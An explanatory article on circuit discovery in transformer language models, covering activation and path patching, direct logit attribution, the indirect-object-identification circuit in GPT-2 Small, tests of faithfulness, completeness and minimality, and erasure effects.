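# Circuit discovery in neural networks: cumulative search and direct logit attribution

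## Circuits, patching and the tests a circuit must pass

Circuit discovery is the search for a small part of a neural network that produces a given behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that a person can follow. When a language model completes a sentence with one name rather than another, the computation runs through well over a hundred parts, even in a small model. Cumulative search and direct logit attribution are two ways of finding which of those parts cause the output. Both represent the network as a graph, and researchers apply the same few tests to the circuits found by either method.

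### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

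Attention heads move information between token positions. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position up to and including it. The match between query and key determines how much the head attends to each position. The head then copies a transformed version of the information at those positions, called the value, to the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time and only transforms the information already there.

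Neither kind of block overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later blocks read from that sum. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, lightly simplified, the stream $x^l$ at layer $l$ changes in two steps:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \sum_h \text{head}^{l,h}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

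(The equations omit a normalisation that rescales each block's input.) The final stream is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of every head and every MLP block. After the last layer, the model normalises this sum and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the architecture, and most circuit research has adopted it.

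Because of this sum, a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 0 wrote without any component in between having to pass it on. If each head and MLP block is a node, an edge runs from every node to every later node that reads its output, and to the final logits. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) put the number of edges in GPT-2 Small at 32,000. A circuit is a subgraph whose nodes or edges together carry out the behaviour.

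The researcher chooses how finely to divide the graph. A node can be a whole head, one of a head's separate query, key and value inputs, a single neuron, or a head at one token position. A finer graph can support a more detailed explanation, but it has more parts to test.

### A worked case: the indirect object

The field's most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 Small should answer with the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John", which appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

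Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and Mary's logit was higher than John's on 99.3% of them. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 means the model gives Mary about 35 times John's probability, since a probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The subtraction also cancels the effect of any component that raises both logits equally, as a component might if it only detects that a name should come next.

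Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that account for most of the model's performance on the task. Each head matters at only some positions in the sentence, so the circuit includes only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Together, the heads list the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

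| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to that following token and produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, pass the signal to the name movers' queries, which lowers their attention to "John" |
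| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are gone |

Attention patterns and a copying test support the labels, in addition to the heads' effect on the output. The name movers put an average attention of 0.59 on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. If the model finds the answer by rejecting whichever name is duplicated, a second mention of Mary should also make it choose John more often. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of prompts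 on which the model scored John above Mary rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they inserted a sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

GPT-2 Small is very small by present standards, but the task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it because the model gets some prompts right and some wrong, and reported an accuracy of 79.7%. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3% came from comparing only the two names. Accuracy will be lower if "Mary" has to be the model's first choice among all tokens.

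### Activation patching

Attention patterns suggest what a head might do. To find out whether the output depends on it, one has to interfere. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with a value from elsewhere, lets the rest of the model run, and measures how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual form with two prompts and three runs. For IOI it goes like this:

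1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect. Zhang and Nanda replace the second "John" with "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". Record the logits.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen head overwrite the output with the stored clean value. Everything after that head recomputes.
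4. Compare the logit difference in the three runs, then go on to the next head.

The comparison usually takes the form of a fraction:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In every run, $LD$ is the logit of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted one. Suppose $LD$ is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run, and −1.4 in the corrupted run with one head restored. The effect is 2.1 out of 7, or 0.3, so restoring this head alone recovers 30% of the logit difference lost to the corruption. The same formula appears in current work, such as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count the letters in a word.

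One pass over the heads does not recover the whole circuit. Zhang and Nanda repeated the procedure on 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. With logit difference as the metric, the sweep detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Every head it flagged belonged to the circuit of Wang and colleagues. Zhang and Nanda concluded that the manual inspection and the more targeted patching in the original study had both been necessary.

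Patching can also start from the clean run and replace one component's value with a corrupted value, an average, or zero. This is called ablation, and it measures how much the output suffers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call restoring a clean value in a corrupted run "denoising" and ablating with a corrupted value "noising", and they warn against treating the two as symmetric. Their argument uses a toy network in which components A and B feed C, and only C feeds the output.

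| | Restoring one part in a corrupted run has an effect for | Ablating one part in a clean run has an effect for |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

In the first row, restoring A does not restore C because B is still wrong, while breaking A is enough to break C. In the second row, breaking A does not break C because B still works. Real transformers contain both arrangements. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like the first row, and parallel heads that duplicate each other behave like the second. Patching one component at a time in only one direction will therefore miss parts of any mechanism that contains a gate which that direction cannot detect.

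Heimersheim and Nanda say that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and ablating it tests whether it is necessary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score other models' answers, labels its patching modes the same way. A component can matter without being necessary. If A and B are interchangeable, neither is necessary, but the network may still use both. Sufficiency can also mislead, because a restored component's value already reflects its inputs from the clean prompt. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy cases, an attention head in the first layer brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, because its stored value already includes the head's contribution.

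The choice of corrupted prompt matters too, since patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. Used deliberately, this is an advantage. Wang and colleagues wanted to know what the S-inhibition heads pass on: the name "John" itself, or the place where it first stood. They built prompts that varied the two independently, patched the four heads' outputs from these into ordinary IOI runs, and read off the logit difference. Inverting the position alone took it from 3.55 to −0.99; inverting the name alone took it only to 1.77. A simple sum fits all six combinations with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

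$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the inverted name. So position counts for more than twice as much as the name, and a corruption that left the positions unchanged would have missed most of what these heads do.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

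When every later component recomputes after a patch, the change in output combines the patched component's direct effect on the output with its indirect effect through later components. A graph with three nodes is enough to separate these effects. Component B has an edge to the output O and another to a later component A, which has its own edge to O.

Let B change from a reference value $b^*$ to $b$. Write $A(b)$ for the value that A takes when B is $b$, and $O(b, a)$ for the output when B is $b$ and A is $a$. Then:

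$$\text{total effect} = O(b, A(b)) - O(b^*, A(b^*))$$
$$\text{direct effect} = O(b, A(b^*)) - O(b^*, A(b^*))$$
$$\text{indirect effect} = O(b^*, A(b)) - O(b^*, A(b^*))$$

To measure the direct effect, one changes B but holds A at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, one holds B at its old value and gives A the value it would have had if B had changed. The definitions go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) states them for averages over many cases.

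Some arithmetic shows how the three relate. Let B go from 0 to 1.

- If $A = 3B$ and $O = 2B + A$, the direct effect is 2, the indirect effect 3 and the total 5. The parts add up.
- If $A = B$ and $O = A \times B$, the output goes from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. The direct and indirect effects are both 0, because neither route does anything unless the other changes with it.
- If $A = 1 - B$ and $O = A + B$, the direct effect is 1, the indirect effect −1 and the total 0. B contributes to the output, and A cancels the contribution exactly.

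The parts are guaranteed to add up only when the system is linear, which a transformer is not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias that applied these definitions to attention heads in GPT-2, found that they did add up approximately for the ten heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT-2 Small. This result leaves open how often the second case occurs elsewhere. Whether an effect is called indirect or total also depends on the choice of cause. In the gender-bias study, the cause is a change in the prompt and the head is the node in between, so the prompt's indirect effect through a head is the quantity that patching the head alone measures. If the head itself is the cause, the same quantity is the head's total effect.

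The third case has a close counterpart in GPT-2 Small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying.

Measuring a head's direct effect takes a more careful intervention, which Wang and colleagues named path patching. They ran the original prompt and a version with three unrelated names, and stored the activations from both. Then they reran the original prompt with one head set to its value from the altered prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. This kept the outputs of later heads from changing, so any change in the logits came from the patched head. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it.

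Wang and colleagues found the rest of the circuit by repeating this step, working backwards from the name movers. They first looked for heads that affected the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. They then looked for heads that affected the values of those four, and found the duplicate token and induction heads. Tracing the induction heads' keys led them to the previous token heads. People chose each step and interpreted each result, and automated methods try to save this labour.

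Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components are nodes. In this experiment the MLP blocks were free to recompute, so a route from a head through an MLP block to the logits counted as direct. Direct logit attribution, in the standard sense, is narrower. It projects the vector that a component wrote to the residual stream onto the output-token directions, which excludes every route through a later block. Some authors use the same name for the change in output when one component alone is patched. That change is a total effect and is better called a single-component patching score. As the cancelling example shows, the two measures can differ by the whole of a component's contribution.

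### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Patching one component at a time yields candidates. The obvious way to test whether a set of candidates amounts to the mechanism is to run that set alone. Wang and colleagues write $C(X)$ for the logits that the model gives on prompt $X$ when every head outside the circuit $C$ has been ablated. They ablate a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences of the same template that contain three different names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information that a name is repeated. $F(C)$ is the circuit's average logit difference over IOI prompts, and $F(M)$ is that of the whole model.

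**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ should be small}$$

For the 26 heads, the gap is 0.46 against an $F(M)$ of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference. This figure covers only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left all MLP blocks in place. When they ablated every MLP block after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The circuit's faithfulness therefore depends on the MLP blocks, and Wang and colleagues do not explain what those blocks contribute.

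Faithfulness alone is too easy to satisfy. Imagine a model with two identical mechanisms side by side, either of which produces the answer. A circuit that contains one of them is perfectly faithful and describes half of what the model does. **Completeness** is the criterion that rules this out. Choose any subset $K$ of the circuit, ablate it both in the circuit and in the full model, and the two should still behave alike:

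$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

In the example, let $K$ be the entire mechanism that was found. Removing $K$ from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, so it fails, while the model still works through the other mechanism. This gap in performance shows that the circuit omitted something.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The gap was small when they removed random subsets or whole groups such as the name movers. But when they built $K$ one head at a time, using a greedy search for the largest gap, the gap rose to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The subsets found by this search mixed heads from several groups and had no evident meaning.

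They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, but testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete. The circuit with the better faithfulness score was therefore a worse description of the model. The greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. This matters for later comparisons, because Conmy and colleagues, among others, grade automatic methods by how well they recover circuits that earlier researchers found by hand, including this one.

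**Minimality** guards against padding. Each component $v$ in the circuit should make a difference in at least some circumstances:

$$\text{for every } v \in C \text{ there is a } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ such that } |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large}$$

The set $K$ accounts for redundant parts. If two mechanisms are interchangeable, removing one makes no difference while the other still works, so the test removes the other first. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing 8.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, a drop of about 22% of its value in the full model. At the other extreme, removing the backup head 9.0 changes it from 0.45 to 0.41. All 26 heads clear a 1% threshold, which is low. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that many other circuit studies do not claim to have found the smallest circuit.

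Later papers often keep the three names and simplify the tests. van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, who look for circuits in a transformer that writes equations to fit numerical data, test completeness with a single ablation. They remove the whole circuit from the model and require that performance fall below a threshold $\delta_c$:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} M_{\downarrow C}(x) \le \delta_c$$

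Here $M_{\downarrow C}$ is the model with the circuit ablated, and the sum runs over the prompts in the dataset $D$. A second version uses accuracy instead of the logit score. This test corresponds to the case $K = C$ in the earlier definition. It takes far less compute and detects an omitted mechanism when the model has two separate ones, but it misses an omitted branch within one mechanism. Suppose that a component $v$ feeds two others, $a$ and $b$, and either of them is enough to produce the output. The circuit $\{v, a\}$ is faithful. Ablating the whole circuit removes $v$, so the behaviour disappears and the circuit passes as complete even though it omits $b$. Taking $K = \{a\}$ reveals the omission, because removing $a$ breaks the circuit while the model can still use $b$. The IOI heads are arranged in much the same way, with the S-inhibition heads feeding several name movers and backups.

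The simplified minimality test has a related problem. van Breda and Acar remove components from the circuit one at a time, and each removal must lower performance by a set amount relative to the full model. In the branching example, removing either $a$ or $b$ alone from the complete circuit $\{v, a, b\}$ changes nothing, so the complete circuit fails the test, while the incomplete $\{v, a\}$ passes all three simplified tests. Circuits described as faithful, complete and minimal in different papers may have met quite different standards.

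A circuit search can score each component separately, as standard direct logit attribution and single-component patching do. Alternatively, it can test components in sequence, as cumulative search does, evaluating each one in a network that earlier decisions have already changed.

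## How direct logit attribution scores components

Each component adds its own vector to the residual stream, and therefore its own share to the logits. Direct logit attribution (DLA), in its standard sense, scores components by calculating that share, without any patching. Some authors, including van Breda and Acar, use the same name for a patching experiment that measures something else.

### From the residual stream to a score

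Take the IOI prompt about Mary and John. The model predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last token. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the vectors added to the stream at that position: the embedding, the output of each head, the output of each MLP block and any bias vectors. The final stream is their sum:

$$x = \sum_i c_i$$

Let $u$ be the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". If the model applied the unembedding matrix to $x$ directly, the logit difference would be $u \cdot x$. The dot product distributes over addition, so component $i$ would contribute $u \cdot c_i$.

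GPT-2 normalises $x$ first, however. Its layer normalisation subtracts the mean $\bar{x}$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

Elhage and colleagues show that most of this causes no difficulty. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation that removes a single dimension of the space, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the same for every input. The mean subtraction and the weights $\gamma$ can therefore move from $x$ to the direction $u$. Multiply $u$ by $\gamma$ entry by entry, subtract the mean of the result, and call the new direction $d$. The logit difference is then

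$$LD = \frac{d \cdot x}{\sigma(x)} + u \cdot \beta = \sum_i \frac{d \cdot c_i}{\sigma(x)} + u \cdot \beta$$

and the DLA score of component $i$ is

$$\text{DLA}_i = \frac{d \cdot c_i}{\sigma(x)}$$

The leftover term $u \cdot \beta$ depends on the two names but not on the rest of the sentence, and it belongs to no component.

The scale $\sigma(x)$ is the only part that cannot be split among the components, because it depends on all of them together. The standard solution is to freeze it by running the model once, recording $\sigma(x)$, and treating it as a constant. All the terms share this divisor, so the scores on one prompt are directly comparable and add up to the logit difference, apart from the fixed term. Elhage and colleagues suggested training models with batch normalisation instead. It uses fixed statistics after training, so there would be no scale to freeze.

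In a small example that illustrates the arithmetic and the effect of freezing, three components write to a two-dimensional stream. The direction $d$ is (1, 0.5), and there is no bias. The components' outputs sum to (2, 1.5), and the scale is the length of that vector, 2.5.

| Component | Output | Dot product with (1, 0.5) | DLA score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
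| B | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.75 | −0.3 | 1.1 |

The logit difference is 1.1. A and B push towards the correct answer and C pushes against it.

If we delete B and let the scale adjust, the stream becomes (1, 0.5) and its length falls to about 1.12. The logit difference rises slightly, from 1.1 to 1.12, even though B has a score of 0.6, because dividing by a smaller length magnifies the contributions of A and C. Deleting only A lowers the logit difference by 0.6, and deleting only C raises it by less than 0.01. Counted as losses, the three changes add up to about 0.58, roughly half of the original 1.1. If we instead freeze the scale at 2.5, deleting a component changes the logit difference by exactly its score.

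The example exaggerates the problem because it has only two dimensions and three components. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions and more than 150 contributions, and a head whose output is short compared with the whole stream hardly changes the stream's length. Freezing the scale is still a convention, and the resulting scores omit how each component changes the others' contributions by changing the scale.

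Some studies leave out the normalisation, as Wang and colleagues did when they projected head outputs onto the directions for names. They acknowledged that the resulting dot products were not properly scaled, but found that the corrections they tried were complicated and gave similar results. Dropping the scale cannot change the order of the components on a single prompt, because the scale divides every score by the same number. It can change the order in an average over many prompts, because prompts whose final residual stream vector has a large norm then count for too much. Dropping the learned weights $\gamma$ can change the order even on a single prompt.

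### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* (2020), popularised the idea of decoding a transformer's internal vectors with its own output matrix. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after a middle layer, as if the network ended there, and reads off the predicted tokens. In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the predictions made sense well before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, the middle layers' predictions included "enormous" and "massive". The predictions usually approached the final answer gradually, but in a sentence about the two meanings of "plasma", the model predicted the word's second occurrence only in the last few layers.

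In May 2021 nostalgebraist extended the method to the separate contributions of the attention and MLP parts of each layer. Elhage and colleagues did the same systematically that December. They argued that because the stream is a sum of many outputs, it is more natural to study how each part of the sum connects to the logits than to treat the stream as the fundamental object. For a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP blocks, they expanded the whole model into a sum of paths. One path runs straight from the token embedding to the logits and can only encode which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other path runs through one head. In such a model, a head influences the logits only through its direct contribution and its effect on the normalisation.

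With a frozen scale, the logit lens at each layer gives the running total of the DLA scores, as in the last column of the table. nostalgebraist instead normalised each layer's stream by its own statistics, which in the example would give 1.0, 1.11 and 1.1 rather than 0.8, 1.4 and 1.1.

Both methods are informative only if the middle of the network represents words in roughly the way the output does. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and carry out the same computation, yet look like nonsense through the lens. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 does not do this because residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the existing representation alone, and because training with weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the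 logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two other openly released language models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It also warned that features may be represented differently from layer to layer, which makes the lens hard to interpret even where it seems to work.

A change of representation changes how DLA divides the total among components, though the sum stays correct. Suppose an early head writes "Mary" in a form orthogonal to the output direction, and a late MLP block converts it to that direction. The early head scores zero, and the whole contribution is assigned to the MLP block. DLA also assumes that what a component writes stays in the residual stream, as Janiak, Rager and colleagues pointed out in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023). If a later component erases it, the earlier component's score still counts a contribution that no longer reaches the logits.

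### What the score leaves out

DLA needs one forward pass, plus one dot product for each component. Patching GPT-2 Small's heads and MLP blocks one at a time takes 156 further runs for every prompt. DLA also needs no corrupted prompt, so the researcher does not have to decide what to replace a component's output with.

The scores also split into smaller parts at no extra cost. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its score is too. Let $A_j$ be the head's attention from the last token to position $j$, $x_j$ the normalised stream that the head reads there, and $W_{OV}$ the matrix that turns what it reads into what it writes. Leaving biases aside,

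$$\text{DLA}_h = \sum_j A_j \, \frac{d \cdot W_{OV}\, x_j}{\sigma(x)}$$

For a name mover head in the IOI circuit, the term for the "Mary" position is the head's attention weight on that position multiplied by how much the copied vector raises the logit for "Mary" relative to "John". An MLP block's contribution splits in the same way into one term per neuron, since each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation.

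The formula takes the attention $A_j$ and the vectors $x_j$ as given, which is the method's main limit. DLA can show that a head copied "Mary" to the output, but not why the head attended to "Mary".

The score is the component's direct causal effect on the logit difference. It equals the amount the logit difference would fall if we subtracted the component's vector from the final stream while holding the scale and every other component's output fixed. Because the score is measured relative to an output of zero, a component that writes the same vector on every prompt can still get a nonzero score. If that vector favours "Mary" over "John", the component gets a positive score whenever "Mary" is the right answer, although it carries no information about the sentence. Averaging over prompts in which the two names swap roles removes this contribution, because $d$ changes sign while the constant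 vector stays the same.

DLA is well suited to finding part of the IOI circuit, the three name movers and two negative name movers, because these heads write the answer, or its opposite, in the form that the unembedding matrix converts into logits. Besides path patching, Wang and colleagues ran what amounts to unscaled DLA on these five heads. They projected each head's output onto the direction for a single name and compared the result with the head's attention to that name. Over 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, while the negative name movers wrote in the opposite direction.

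In the intact model, four of the eight backup heads behave much like the ordinary name movers. Two others attend to both names equally and copy both, so their contributions to the logit difference should largely cancel. The last two mainly copy "John", which should give them negative scores. Wang and colleagues chose all eight for their direct influence after ablating the name movers, and scores from the intact model do not show that role.

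DLA cannot show the importance of the other 13 heads, half of the circuit, for two reasons. Nine of them are duplicate token, previous token and induction heads, which write their relevant output at the second "John" or at the token after the first one. The logits at the end of the sentence are computed only from the residual stream at the last position, so what these nine heads write elsewhere is not a term in the sum. The four S-inhibition heads write at the last position and get a score, but they mostly write a signal about where the first "John" stood, which the name movers use to direct their attention. That signal need not point from "John" towards "Mary" in the output space, so a low DLA score is no evidence that these heads are unimportant.

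Elhage and colleagues described a simpler case of the same kind in a two-layer model. An induction head in the second layer finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. To find the right position, it depends entirely on a first-layer head that marks each position with the token before it. DLA assigns the induction head its full contribution to the prediction, but the first-layer head's score does not include its role in finding that position.

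### The same name for a patching score

In their study of a transformer that writes equations, van Breda and Acar describe direct logit attribution as patching out one component at a time and measuring how much the logit changes. Their contrast between this and cumulative methods is useful, but the quantity they describe differs from the one derived above.

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates the two with a formula for the logits, which extends easily to the logit difference. Suppose a head writes $a$. Let $r$ be everything that reaches the final stream without depending on $a$, and $R(a)$ everything that later components write when the head writes $a$. With the scale frozen, and leaving out the fixed bias term,

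$$LD(a) = \frac{d \cdot \big(r + a + R(a)\big)}{\sigma}$$

Standard DLA is the middle term, $d \cdot a / \sigma$. If one patches the head so that it writes $a^*$ instead, and lets the rest of the model run, the logit difference falls by

$$LD(a) - LD(a^*) = \frac{d \cdot (a - a^*)}{\sigma} + \frac{d \cdot \big(R(a) - R(a^*)\big)}{\sigma}$$

The first term is the difference between two DLA scores. The second is the change's effect through later components, which DLA omits. The total effect of the patch is the single-component patching score. It equals the sum of the two terms if the scale stays fixed, but the scale can change in a real patched run.

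In the earlier example, suppose that component C reads A and writes (−0.5, 0.25) multiplied by the first entry of A's output. When A writes (2, 0), C writes (−1, 0.5), as before. Setting A to zero makes C's output zero too. The stream is then (1, 1), and with the scale still at 2.5 the logit difference is 0.6. A's patching score is therefore 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5, while its DLA score is 0.8. The scores differ by 0.3 because A also lowers the logit difference by that amount through C. B and C don't influence any later components, so their patching scores equal their DLA scores, 0.6 and −0.3. A ranks first by DLA but behind B by patching. The patching scores add up to only 0.8, because they count C's negative contribution twice, once under A and once under C.

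Van Breda and Acar's example of the approach is *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* by Liu, Mao and Wen (2025). Liu and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, decides whether a document answers a search query. They accurately call their method activation patching. The clean prompt contained a relevant document, so the correct answer was "yes", and the corrupted prompt contained an irrelevant one, so the correct answer was "no". They restored one clean activation at a time and averaged the usual patching fraction over 100 queries. They call this average an indirect effect, with the prompt as the cause, but it is a total effect of the head itself.

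Among the model's 1,024 heads, two stood out at the last token: head 4 of layer 15 and head 1 of layer 31, the final layer. Liu and colleagues used something like standard DLA only at this stage, to check these two heads. They multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix and looked at the tokens with the highest values. For the head in the final layer, the top token was consistently "yes" or "no". For the head in layer 15, the top tokens looked fairly random, and Liu and colleagues suggested that it steers later processing instead of writing the answer itself. Because they looked at the top tokens and not the difference between "yes" and "no", the layer-15 head may still make some direct contribution. But half the network lies between that head and the output, and the two measures can disagree most on components like this.

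Even within the second meaning, scores can measure different things. Liu and colleagues restored clean activations in a corrupted run, while van Breda and Acar removed components from an intact one. Heimersheim and Nanda's toy network showed that these two tests can pick out different components. To interpret a component's score, a reader therefore needs to know more than the method's name, including whether later components could respond and whether the researcher was adding or removing information.

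### From a ranking to a circuit

One way to turn a list of scores into a circuit is to keep the $k$ components with the highest scores. Liu and colleagues chose heads this way for their ablation tests, though they did not claim that the result was a full circuit. They took the 20 heads with the largest effects at each of four places in the prompt: the document, the query, the instruction and the last token. When they replaced the outputs of all these heads with averages, the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell from 0.91 to 0.47 on single-document prompts, where they put chance at 0.5. Ablating 80 random heads left it at 0.91. Ablating just the top 20 for the last token lowered it to 0.55, while ablating just the top 20 for the document lowered it only to 0.90.

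These results are good evidence that the model depends on the selected heads as a group. They do not show that 20 is the right number for any position, or that the selected heads could do the task without the rest. Liu and colleagues say they cannot claim sufficiency or minimality.

A performance threshold can instead determine the size of the circuit. Van Breda and Acar start with every component patched and restore components one at a time, beginning with the one whose individual removal did the most damage. They stop when the logit score or the accuracy reaches a threshold, which they set within 10 percentage points of the full model. A looser tolerance in this faithfulness test gives a smaller circuit from the same ranking, and a threshold on accuracy can stop the process at a different point from a threshold on logits.

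Standard DLA scores add up to the logit difference, but they do not replace the test. One could skip it and keep components until their scores account for, say, 90% of the difference. In the three-component example, A alone accounts for 0.8 of the 1.1, or 73%, and A and B together account for 1.4, or 127%. Both selections miss the true value by 0.3. The 90% rule chooses A and B, but only because it leaves out the component that works against them. Ranking by absolute size would at least treat strong negative components as important, but one cannot tell from the scores whether a circuit should include them.

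A deeper problem is that DLA scores components by their behaviour in the intact model, and they receive different inputs when a circuit runs on its own. The name movers score highly because the S-inhibition heads have directed their attention to "Mary". When Wang and colleagues removed all four S-inhibition heads from their circuit, it lost more than 90% of its logit difference, although every name mover was still there. Adding up the name movers' original scores would not have predicted this loss.

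The same dependence affects restoring components in rank order. If the name movers are restored first and the S-inhibition heads near the end, performance may stay flat for a long time and then jump. Every component restored in between becomes part of the circuit, whether or not the task needs it. In one experiment, van Breda and Acar, who ranked components by patching scores, saw such a plateau over the first 50 components.

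Patching scores credit upstream components for their effects through later ones, but they have a similar weakness when components are redundant. If two heads are interchangeable, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both can rank at the bottom even though a working circuit needs at least one of them. Once the circuit includes one, adding the other has no effect. A single score per head can't capture this, because each head's value depends on whether the other is present.

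A ranking also restricts which circuits the search can find. GPT-2 Small's 156 heads and MLP blocks have about $9 \times 10^{46}$ subsets, but cutting a ranked list at every possible point yields only 157 of them, including the empty circuit. The search therefore takes little compute, but if a needed head ranks below 40 irrelevant ones, every circuit that includes that head also includes those 40.

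## Where direct logit attribution misjudges causes

Direct logit attribution (DLA), in its standard sense, measures only a component's direct effect, but researchers often read the score more broadly, as a measure of how much the model's output depends on that component. Some authors also use the name for the single-component patching score, which lets later components respond and so fails in different cases.

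### Erasure

Suppose an early head writes a vector that adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head reads that vector and writes its negative. DLA gives the early head a score of 2 and the later head a score of −2, so both look important. Ablating the early head doesn't change the logit difference, because the later head then has nothing to cancel, so the early head's patching score is zero. The later head's patching score is still −2, because ablating it alone lets the early head's contribution through. Erasure therefore makes the DLA scores of both heads misleading, but only the later head's patching score.

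Elhage and colleagues had suggested a reason for a network to do this. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the components that write to it, so some components might clear out old information to make room. Janiak and colleagues looked for such behaviour in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. To track whether a component's output $b$ is still present in a later state of the stream $a$, they used a projection ratio:

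$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and a ratio of 0 means nothing remains along its direction. If a head writes (2, 0) and the residual stream is later (0.2, 4), the ratio is 0.1.

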